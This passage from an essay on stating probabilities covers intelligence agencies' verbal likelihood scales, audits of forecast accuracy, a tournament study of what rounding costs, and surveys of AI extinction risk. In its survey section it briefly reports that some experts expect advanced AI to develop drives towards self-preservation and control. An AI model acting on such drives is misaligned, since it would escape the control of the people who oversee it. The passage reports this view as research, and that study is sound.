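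Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, take this story from a 1979 book by Peter Wyden, who wrote that Gray was still troubled in 1977 by his failure to insist on figures. Because the chiefs didn't write down 30%, the figure depends on Gray's memory, which needs to be treated with some caution. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, use "a fair chance" to illustrate how hindsight can mislead forecasters. They expect people to remember the phrase as having meant a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did.

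We can't know whether Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if he had seen the number. But he would have known that his advisers thought the plan was more likely to fail than succeed, which he couldn't tell from the phrase.

### Officials' case against numbers

In January 1976, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, tried adding percentages to judgements in selected reports, along with a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, thought that if weather forecasters could be more precise, analysts could too.

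The agency then asked 750 readers for their opinion. Only 128 replied, but most liked the percentages and few liked the letters. From July the agency gave percentages for all the major judgements in one series of reports and dropped the letters. The practice probably continued until about 1979, by which time the officials who had pushed for it had left. In a separate study, researchers interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence, and none of them mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow.

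Several analysts in the trial warned that percentages could convey "a degree of precision not justified by the data at hand". Mark Lowenthal similarly wrote in a leading textbook on intelligence that numeric probabilities risk conveying "a degree of precision that does not exist". He asked what distinguishes a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except the analyst's greater conviction, and concluded that the analyst is "back to relying on gut feeling". The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US agencies, made the 2007 remark about implying "more rigor than we intend".

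Lowenthal's question can be answered if there are enough forecasts to check. If events given a 7 in 10 chance happen more often than events given a 6 in 10 chance, the analyst's greater conviction contains information, even if it comes from gut feeling. The forecasting tournament that Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed allows this test. The DIA's trial didn't, because the agency copied weather forecasters' use of percentages but, unlike them, never consistently tracked whether its judgements were accurate. One analyst gave the lack of tracking as a reason why percentages hadn't always worked well.

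The DIA's survey gives a little support to the council's worry about readers. Those who liked the percentages said the figures made them more confident in the information and in the agency's judgement, though nobody had shown that the judgements deserved more confidence.

### The official scale

The US agencies eventually compromised. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of seven terms, and gives each term a percentage range.

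| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

While drafting the directive, the office proposed letting analysts choose between numbers and words, but the final text requires the words. Two later amendments, on an ombudsman for analysts and annual training, did not change the scale. The directive is still listed in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*.

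The steps are narrow at the ends of the scale and wide between the ends and the middle. "Unlikely" covers 25 percentage points and "almost no chance" only 4. The scale therefore suits small risks, since it puts 2% and 15% in different steps. But it has no term for chances below 1%, such as AIRO's estimate for 2030.

The directive also requires analysts to distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgement, and not to put both in the same sentence. Kent's scale covered only likelihood. Confidence here means roughly how good the evidence and reasoning are, so this rule addresses the objection about an estimate's basis, while the likelihood scale addresses the objection about its granularity. But the directive does not define levels such as "high confidence".

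US intelligence agencies have not always stated likelihood separately from confidence. Their 2017 report on Russian interference in the US presidential election included a scale of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgements. On the claim that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" and the National Security Agency "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely or only that the evidence was weaker.

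Some analysts think even seven steps are too many. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an article in The Cipher Brief by a former analyst, proposes four categories. The analyst had written and edited thousands of assessments and recalls that only a tiny percentage used the framework. The analyst also complains that the scale requires people to judge human behaviour in steps of five percentage points, though for most of the scale the steps are 10 to 25 points wide. Still, the complaint shows that replacing percentages with defined words doesn't end complaints about precision.

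### The compound in Abbottabad

In 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be hiding. Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012) describes the discussions. One of the CIA officers leading the search was 95% sure that bin Laden was there. Many other officials said about 80%, but some said 40% or 30%. Obama complained that such probabilities "disguised uncertainty" and didn't give him more useful information. He decided to treat the chance as 50–50.

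Obama's advisers disagreed about as widely as Kent's board had, but he could see the disagreement because they gave him numbers. If they had agreed on one phrase, as the board did, he might never have found out. He had reason to complain that he couldn't tell from the numbers why his advisers disagreed or whose judgement to trust, and for that he also needed the reasons behind each estimate.

A 50–50 chance was also a poor summary of the estimates he had heard. A simple average of 95%, 80%, 40% and 30% is about 61%, and the average across all the officials would have been higher because so many of them were near 80%. The difference would have mattered if he needed to be, say, 60% sure before ordering the raid.

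Bin Laden was in the compound, so the officer who said 95% gets the best score, but one outcome can't show whether officials' probabilities are reliable.

### Audits of intelligence forecasts

In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes published one of the largest audits, covering 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's intelligence secretariat. According to Friedman's summary, the forecasts were systematically underconfident. Events the analysts thought likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. The analysts' probabilities were too close to 50%, so the analysts were claiming less knowledge than they had.

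Barnes also wrote a 2016 paper about that unit's use of numeric probabilities, which Friedman, Baker and colleagues list among the few such experiments in foreign policy analysis. An earlier study by Mandel, Barnes and a colleague covered 580 numeric forecasts about the Middle East and Africa, made between March 2005 and October 2006. After a statistical adjustment, the forecasts accounted for about 58% of the variation in outcomes, compared with none if every forecast had been the same.

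Most intelligence reports contain no numeric probabilities to score, so Lehner and colleagues had readers infer them from the text. They extracted 237 predictions from 14 documents, two of them US National Intelligence Estimates and the rest from the private companies Stratfor and Jane's. For each prediction, at least three readers wrote down the probability they thought the document implied, regardless of what they believed themselves. Other people, who hadn't seen the documents, researched whether each predicted event had happened and settled 187 of the predictions.

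The paper groups the predictions by the average probability readers assigned to them. The share of events that happened differed from that probability by 11 percentage points on average. For example, 41 of the 51 events given about 90% happened (80%). The predictions were about as well calibrated as the 580 numeric forecasts, but they were worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The paper argues that this second comparison is unfair because short reports leave out the easy predictions.

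Vague forecasts can therefore contain information. But the audit used the average of several readers' interpretations, while an official normally has only his or her own. Two of the readers differed by about nine percentage points on average across all the predictions. Three readers inferred probabilities of 70%, 50% and 30% from a prediction that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq, and the people checking the outcome couldn't agree on whether this had happened.

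One Stratfor forecast said that the nuclear crisis would "likely" end with Iran "backing down". Replacing "likely" with 70% would clarify the probability but wouldn't settle whether the forecast came true, because each side could describe a settlement as a victory. Estimates of AI "doom" with no date have the same problem.

Smaller audits of US intelligence have given mixed results. Friedman cites a study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were very overconfident at first but improved over the years. Another study, of 99 forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others and poor calibration overall.

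### Two thousand officials

In a much larger study, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials at four military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States between 2015 and 2023. They came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, and about a quarter were civilians. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and judged the chance that each was true, for a total of 63,130 judgements. Most statements were about existing facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

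The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that.

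The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were shown. For example, Friedman asked half of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State group, and the other half for the chance that the Islamic State group had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of the questions.

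Some officials answered with terms from an official scale instead of numbers, and they were overconfident too. The statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. The overconfidence was greater for forecasts than for facts, although the forecasts may have been harder.

Before starting the survey, 689 officials spent about two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been, with a graph of those groups' results. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who didn't see the explanation. Nearly all the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The officials who read the explanation still did worse on average than someone who always answered 50%. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

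The Canadian analysts were too cautious, while Friedman's officials were far too confident. A likely reason is that the analysts were making forecasts for intelligence reports about the region they covered, while the officials were answering quick questions on many subjects. Friedman says his results measure intuition, not careful analysis. A probability of AI catastrophe improvised in an interview is probably more like the officials' answers, even if the speaker is an expert on AI.

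### Badly calibrated numbers that still carry information

The statements that Friedman's officials thought likely were true much more often than the ones they thought unlikely, so their numbers were informative. But the officials greatly exaggerated the difference, and most of them would have scored better by saying "I don't know" every time, which seems to support the critics. Anybody who knew about the exaggeration could correct their answers, for example by reading "90%" as 57% and "10%" as 32%.

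| Official's answer | Share of statements that were true | Average Brier score as stated | Always answering 50% | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 0.354 | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.218 |

These scores are calculated with the formula for the average Brier score. Answers of 90% and 10% both score worse than an answer of 50% would, but better once corrected. The gain over 50% is small for answers of 90%, where the officials knew little, and larger for answers of 10%. The correction would work less well on new questions with a different mix of true and false statements.

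Lowenthal and the National Intelligence Council worried that numeric estimates overstate what analysts know. The audits show that they often do, but also why leaving out the number doesn't solve the problem. Kent's board couldn't learn from its Yugoslavia estimate, because members who had meant 20% and members who had meant 80% could both say that "serious possibility" had been about right. Lehner and colleagues needed teams of readers to infer probabilities from vague reports, when the analysts who wrote them could have stated those probabilities themselves. Friedman could tell the officials how overconfident their predecessors had been because those predecessors had given answers he could score.

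Nobody can work out a similar correction for estimates of AI catastrophe, and applying Friedman's would be a mistake. It would raise every 10% estimate to 32%, but only because about a third of the statements his officials thought very unlikely turned out to be true. The tendency to believe whatever statement one is shown may already lead people to overestimate the chance of catastrophe when asked about it.

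Researchers can look for that second bias before the outcome is known. They can ask one group for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and a similar group for the chance that it won't.

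## The forecasting tournament: what rounding costs

If forecasters can't tell a 15% chance from a 20% chance, replacing both figures with the same number shouldn't make their forecasts less accurate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues used this idea to test the granularity charge on events whose outcomes the researchers already knew. They call the accuracy lost by rounding "returns to precision". These returns can be negative, because rounding may make exaggerated forecasts less extreme.

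### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Between 2011 and 2015, volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. The agency wrote questions that judges could settle later but didn't look for subjects that suited statistical models.

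Friedman and colleagues kept the yes-or-no questions and the people who had made at least 25 predictions in a year. That left 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions. The project had randomly assigned some people to teams and given some an hour's training in forecasting. Each year it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters", who generally remained more accurate than the others in later years.

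The researchers first gave every forecast a Brier score. They then divided the scale from 0 to 100% into steps and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its step. A reader can infer from verbs such as "we judge" only that a claim is probably true, so the researchers treated these verbs as a two-step scale, with midpoints of 25% and 75%. They treated low, moderate and high confidence as a three-step scale, with midpoints of 16.7%, 50% and 83.3%. They also tried two seven-step scales, one with equal steps and the other the official 2015 scale, whose steps are narrower at the ends. If a forecast fell on a boundary between steps, they rounded it up or down at random.

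Finally, they scored the rounded forecasts and calculated the percentage change in Brier score for each question. For example, if a group's average score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, rounding had worsened the score by 25%. They compared questions rather than single forecasts because many forecasts of the same event aren't independent evidence. This reduced the sample from 888,328 forecasts to 380 questions and made it harder for a small loss of accuracy to reach statistical significance.

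### What each scale cost

The table gives the average loss across questions, with the median in brackets.

| Group | Brier score before rounding | Official seven words | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 (0.121) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 (0.162) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
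| Trained teams | 0.136 (0.100) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

All but two of these losses were statistically significant. The exceptions were the 1.9% average loss for all forecasters and the 0.2% median loss for untrained individuals, both from rounding to seven equal steps.

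The results clearly count against very vague language. Writing only "we judge that this will happen" discards a lot of what even an untrained forecaster knows. Trained teams lost more from rounding than untrained individuals did because their forecasts contained more information.

The case against seven well-defined words is much weaker. Friedman and colleagues emphasise, correctly, that the official scale made forecasts consistently less accurate, but the average loss was 0.7%, which is only about 0.001 on a Brier score of 0.153. A critic who wants forecasters to use seven steps instead of 101 could accept this result and reply that most people would lose very little accuracy.

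### Why the superforecasters' losses look so large

The 562% loss is an average of the percentage changes in Brier score on separate questions, and these changes are enormous when the original error was tiny. It doesn't mean that the superforecasters' average Brier score became more than six times as high. That would put it at about 0.62, and a forecast of 25% or 75% can never score worse than 0.5625.

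Suppose a superforecaster gives a 2% chance to something that doesn't happen. Her Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, an increase of more than 15,000%, although 0.0625 is still a good score. A few questions like this can greatly raise the average percentage loss, so the median is a better guide to a typical question. For the official scale, the superforecasters' median loss was 1.7%, or about 0.0005 on a Brier score of 0.032.

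The position of the steps also matters. Rounding to seven equal steps made the superforecasters' scores 40.4% worse on average, while rounding to the official seven words made them 6.1% worse. The equal scale moves a forecast of 1% to about 7%, while the official scale moves it to about 3%. Part of the loss can therefore come from the choice of midpoint rather than from merging different forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that the best single number for a group of forecasts is the share of those events that happened, which needn't be the midpoint. Friedman and colleagues also replaced forecasts with the average forecast in each step, and their findings held up.

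### The cost of rounding one forecast

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives events a probability *p* has an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes for anyone who always predicts the correct base rate. Reporting a rounded figure *m* instead adds

(*p* − *m*)²

to her expected score. The table applies this to estimates of 2% and 15%.

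| Scale | 2% becomes | Added to Brier score | 15% becomes | Added to Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official seven words | 3% | 0.0001 | 12.5% | 0.0006 |
| Seven equal steps | 7.1% | 0.0026 | 21.4% | 0.0041 |
| Three steps | 16.7% | 0.0215 | 16.7% | 0.0003 |
| Two steps | 25% | 0.0529 | 25% | 0.0100 |

A coarser scale can distort a particular estimate less if one of its midpoints happens to be close, as with 15% on a three-step scale. On average, though, the loss falls quickly as the number of steps rises. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) expected diminishing returns in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, an early draft of the tournament study, but saw no theoretical basis for predicting where they would become negligible. The formula gives a rough answer for an ideal case. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%,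 her average Brier score is 1/6, and rounding to *N* equal steps adds 1/(12*N*²).

| Equal steps | Added to Brier score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0208 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 0.0017 | 1.0% |
| 11 | 0.0007 | 0.4% |
| 101 | 0.00001 | 0.005% |

Rounding to seven equal steps would worsen even a perfect forecaster's Brier score by only about 1%. Finer steps barely improve the score, so the small losses in the tournament don't show that people can make only seven distinctions.

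The formula also shows that misunderstanding a word can add far more error than rounding to it. If a forecaster who means 15% writes "very unlikely" and her reader takes it to mean 12.5%, the official scale's value, the loss is 0.0006. If she writes "unlikely" and the reader takes it to mean 35%, the loss is 0.04, about 64 times as much. The tournament study leaves this out because it assumes that every reader takes each word to mean exactly its midpoint, but the experiments on verbal probabilities suggest that few readers would.

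### Small losses and large decisions

Changing a forecast from 2% to 3% barely changes its Brier score, but it raises the stated risk by half. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the difference is 80 million expected deaths. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 2.5%, an official who heard 3% would accept it and one who heard 2% would reject it.

Compared with the Brier score, the log score penalizes errors at small probabilities more heavily. Rounding 2% to 3% worsens a calibrated forecaster's expected log score by about 0.0019, and rounding 15% to 12.5% worsens it by about 0.0027. The second penalty is therefore only 1.4 times the first, compared with six times under the Brier score. Forecasters get their best expected result under either score by reporting their true probabilities, so neither score is the single correct measure of the loss of accuracy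 from rounding.

The choice of score can also affect how forecasters learn. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to predict news events, rewarding each copy with a different score. The copy trained on the log score was better calibrated than the one trained on the Brier score, with an average gap between forecasts and outcomes of 4.3 percentage points instead of 5.7. The copy trained on the Brier score had a slightly better Brier score. These differences are small, and the main comparison used only one trained copy for each score.

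*The Probability Conflation* (2023) challenges Tetlock and his colleagues to prove that refining an estimate from 15% to 17% would make a difference in any practical situation, such as a military one. Friedman and colleagues concede that a few percentage points won't change many decisions. But they reply that officials make so many decisions that a few points will matter in some of them, and that people can't always tell in advance which ones. This is a good reason not to discard information, but it doesn't show that a two-point difference in a forecast reflects any information.

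### How many steps a person can use

To find out how finely people could divide the probability scale, the researchers rounded forecasts to more and more steps until the median loss of accuracy was no longer significant at the 5% level. Across 375 questions, this took an average of 6.1 steps, and 42% of the questions needed more than seven.

The researchers also repeated the test for each person. The average superforecaster could reliably use 11.3 steps, each about nine percentage points wide. That is more steps than the official scale has, but far fewer than the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100. Other people could use fewer. In the study's simplest statistical model, a man of average age and accuracy who had never been a superforecaster could use between three and four steps.

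These numbers support the critics' case, but they depend partly on how many forecasts each person made. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 15% many times and we round each forecast to 12.5%. Rounding improves her Brier score by about 0.007 each time the event doesn't happen and worsens it by about 0.043 each time it does. The average loss of 0.0006 is so small compared with these changes that she would need about 2,200 independent forecasts for a standard one-sided test to have an even chance of detecting it. Nobody in the tournament could answer more than 380 questions. With 380 forecasts at 15%, the test would have an even chance of detecting the loss if rounding shifted each forecast by about six percentage points.

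The limit of 11 steps therefore shows how much precision the researchers could detect, not how much the superforecasters had. People who answered more questions could use more steps, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a larger sample from that of experience. Most people who give a probability of AI catastrophe have no published set of scored forecasts, so nobody can run the test on them.

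Forecasters who had the hour of training could use about two-thirds of a step more, and those who worked in teams about half a step more. Training and teamwork probably caused these gains, because the project assigned both at random. Once the researchers accounted for accuracy, people who were better with numbers, had more education or scored higher on tests of reasoning couldn't use noticeably more steps than others.

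About half of all forecasts in the tournament were multiples of 10%, and another quarter were other multiples of 5%. The researchers expected rounding to reduce accuracy more for people who avoided multiples of ten, but found no significant evidence of this among people with similar accuracy. Giving exact figures doesn't make someone a better judge, though more skilled forecasters do tend to give them. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that typical forecasters tended to use multiples of ten, while superforecasters were most likely to use figures such as 13%.

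### Forecasts close to zero

Most of the argument about AI catastrophe concerns low probabilities, so it matters whether people can make fine distinctions near the bottom of the scale. The researchers measured how much accuracy forecasts lost when rounded to seven equal steps, and did so separately for different parts of the scale.

| Original forecast | All forecasters: average loss | All forecasters: median loss | Superforecasters: average loss | Superforecasters: median loss |
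|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% | 3.4% | −0.5% | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| 15–28% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| 29–42% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| 43–56% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The top of the scale mirrors the bottom, because a 90% chance that something will happen is a 10% chance that it won't.

Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every part of the scale. For forecasters as a whole, the median effect of rounding forecasts between 0 and 14% to about 7% was a better score. With the log score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improvement was 7.5%. Estimates of 2% and 10% both fall in the 0 to 14% range.

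Rounding can improve forecasts when forecasters are overconfident. If someone gives a 2% chance to many events, rounding those forecasts to 7.1% improves the Brier score whenever more than about 4.6% of the events happen. People who say 2% when they should say 6% therefore score better on the coarser scale.

Very overconfident people would gain from even cruder rounding. For the national security officials Friedman surveyed, changing every answer of 10% to 25% would have improved the average Brier score on those statements from 0.266 to about 0.223. Rounding to a two-step scale would have given these officials better scores than their own numbers did, although it made the scores of untrained individuals in the tournament 15% worse.

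AI forecasters may benefit from a similar correction. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of tournaments between AI systems and people, reports that limiting how high or low a forecast could go was the practice that best distinguished the more successful winners from the other winners. This is a correlation, so the limits may not have caused the difference.

Mistakes in recording outcomes can also make extreme forecasts look worse than they are. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of a large set of events a 0.1% chance, but judges record 2% of all outcomes wrongly. The events will then appear to happen about 2.1% of the time, and a forecast of 2% will seem better than the correct one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that, with such errors, moving forecasts away from the extremes can improve their log score.

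Even with perfect records, very small probabilities take many questions to check. Suppose somebody gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, this would happen about one time in 20, which is only just surprising enough to suggest that 1% was too high.

### Short questions answered in numbers

People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues checked whether easy, last-minute predictions explained their results. They separated out the 109,240 forecasts made in the final two weeks with probabilities of 5% or less, or 95% or more, and divided the rest into three equal groups by how far ahead they were made. The findings were similar in each group, and a question's region and topic were weak predictors of how many steps forecasters could use. But the study contains no forecasts made several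 years ahead, and every question had an outcome that judges could record.

The participants were also volunteers, mostly American men, with an average age of 40. More than half had completed postgraduate training. They may have been more interested in forecasting than most experts interviewed about AI.

A more serious limit is that everybody answered in percentages. The study compares exact numbers with the same numbers after rounding, so it doesn't compare people who think in numbers with people who think in words. The researchers argue that they couldn't have scored verbal forecasts fairly, because "high confidence" could mean 70% or 90%.

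In the earlier experiment at the National War College, officials' Brier scores were 6% to 14% worse when they answered in numbers than when they answered in words. That is a much larger loss than the 0.7% for forecasters in the tournament when the researchers rounded their numbers to the official seven words. For people without practice, being asked for a number could reduce accuracy more than the extra detail improves it.

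### Noise in place of rounding

Rounding is an imperfect test because it can improve a forecast's score by luck. If somebody gives a 75% chance to an event that happens, rounding to 79% improves the score. Such accidents tend to cancel out across thousands of forecasts but not across a few dozen. Very coarse rounding also moves forecasts towards 50%, which improves the worst forecasters' scores.

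Another method is to add random noise to the forecasts and measure how quickly their scores get worse. The noise changes the odds rather than the probability, so a move from 1% to 2% counts as large and a move from 50% to 51% as trivial. For example, if the noise doubles or halves the odds with equal chance, a forecast of 15% becomes 26% or 8%, and a forecast of 2% becomes 3.9% or 1%. Researchers score the altered forecasts, repeat the process many times and average the results. If a little noise makes the scores much worse, the original numbers seem to have been precise.

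With the log score, however, this test can't distinguish knowledge from guesswork. Doubling or halving the odds of a 15% forecast, with equal probability, worsens its average log score from 1.897 to 1.928 if the event happens and from 0.163 to 0.193 if it doesn't, a loss of 0.031 in both cases. For any forecast, the average loss is the same whether or not the event happens, as long as the noise is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by any given factor. A forecaster who knew the true chances and one who invented the same numbers would therefore lose the same amount.

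The Brier score works better here because the damage from noise depends on how often the forecast events happen. The same noise adds an average of 0.0085 to the Brier score of a 15% forecast if such events happen 15% of the time, but only 0.0022 if they happen 30% of the time. Researchers could compare a forecaster's loss with that of a perfectly calibrated person making the same forecasts. The noise method would still need a large set of resolved questions, and it couldn't assess an individual estimate.

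### Tests with AI systems and questions about AI

No published study seems to have repeated the rounding test on forecasts about AI. The closest recent experiment varied the response scale, which the tournament didn't do, but it tested language models. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had models answer questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer. The confidence scale ran from 0 to 100 in some versions of the task and ended at 5, 10, 20 or 50 in others.

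On the 0–100 scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its answers. After the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy, the models' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. The 0–5 scale gave the weakest separation for every model. A scale can therefore be too fine as well as too coarse, at least for these models.

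This matters for projects such as AIRO, which relies on AI forecasters, but confidence in a quiz answer differs from a forecast of a disaster. The models may also give round numbers because such numbers are common in their training text, which wouldn't explain why people give them.

Testing human forecasts about AI would require many questions with known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022 about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had resolved, a tenth as many as in the Good Judgment study. Even if all 38 had been about AI, they would be too few to show whether anyone can tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance.

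## Surveys of AI risk: how stable the numbers are

Researchers can check whether estimates of AI catastrophe are consistent, even though nobody can score them for accuracy. A person's answer should stay the same when someone rephrases the question or repeats it a week later, but it should change when the question is about a different outcome, such as extinction rather than any catastrophe.

### Who answered, and what they said

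In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They spent four months estimating long-term risks to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Their rewards depended partly on how well they predicted each other's answers.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences since 2016. In its main question on AI risk, the group asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but lose control of what happens to them. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, and AI Impacts reported a response rate of 15%. The group ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's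 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives a response rate of 10% and 1,580 usable replies.

Other surveys have polled the US public (Rethink Priorities, 2024) or people at events about AI risk. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote.

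| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | |
| College graduates | extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% | |
| AI experts, 2022 | extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | extinction or disempowerment, no date | 10% | 18.3% |
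| US public | extinction from AI by 2100 | about 15% | |
| Attendees of a summit on existential security, February 2026 | extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience before the Harvard talk, March 2026 | extinction or disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The people in the last two rows had chosen to attend events about the danger, so it isn't surprising that they gave the highest figures. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts has the opposite problem, because its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

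The difference between the two surveys of the public is harder to explain. Both covered extinction from AI by 2100, but the median was 2% in one and about 15% in the other, by Rethink Priorities. The first sampled 912 college graduates, and the wording may also have differed. A third survey, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, reports a US median of 5% for extinction from any cause this century, a third of Rethink Priorities' median for AI alone. A consistent group could not give both answers, because extinction from any cause is at least as likely as extinction from AI. The most common answer in Rethink Priorities' survey was only about 1%, so even its own median doesn't describe a typical respondent.

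### Disagreement between people

Among the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of estimates of extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%. The upper figure is 48 times the lower, while the experts' and superforecasters' medians differed by a factor of eight. If the true probability were 1.7%, an expert who said 0.25% and one who said 12% would each be off by a factor of about seven. At any other value, one of them would be off by more.

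Badly wrong numbers can still be informative, as the national security officials' answers were. Someone whose estimates are consistently too high may still be good at judging which of two risks is larger, or whether a risk has grown.

The tournament's answers do have this kind of order. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI this century was 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters. Both groups thought a catastrophe was several times as likely as extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but roughly a tenth as likely to cause extinction. That makes sense if a nuclear war could kill a great many people but would probably leave survivors. Superforecasters also more than quadrupled their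 estimate of extinction from AI when told to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Random guessing would not produce this pattern, but a shared mistaken theory could.

The numbers also reflect different ideas about what AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) did not ask for probabilities but asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. He found two clusters of views, with some experts seeing future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people could switch off if it behaved badly, and others expecting advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks averaged 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry.

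Field thinks much of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable) fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read that research. Only about a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, and most of those had been in the same fellowship. Still, if one expert says 1% because she thinks AI will remain a tool and another says 20% because he doesn't, their numbers partly reflect what they believe.

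Agreement among answers can also mislead, because the answers may not be independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. According to the paper, their answers are not independent judgements and probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts. Earlier polls may also influence human researchers, since anyone who answered in December 2024 could have seen the 2023 results.

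### Different wordings of the question

AI Impacts tests its wording by randomly giving researchers different versions of the extinction question. In 2023, one version had no date, one specified the next hundred years, and one asked about people's inability to control advanced AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. It argues that the median researcher must therefore put the overall risk at 5% or more, because the overall risk can't be lower than the risk within a century.

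The survey results are fairly stable, with one oddity. In the 2022 survey, the median probability was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% when the question specified loss of control. The second outcome is included in the first, so a consistent person can't think it more likely. However, different people answered the two versions, and the true median may have been close to the line between 5% and 10%.

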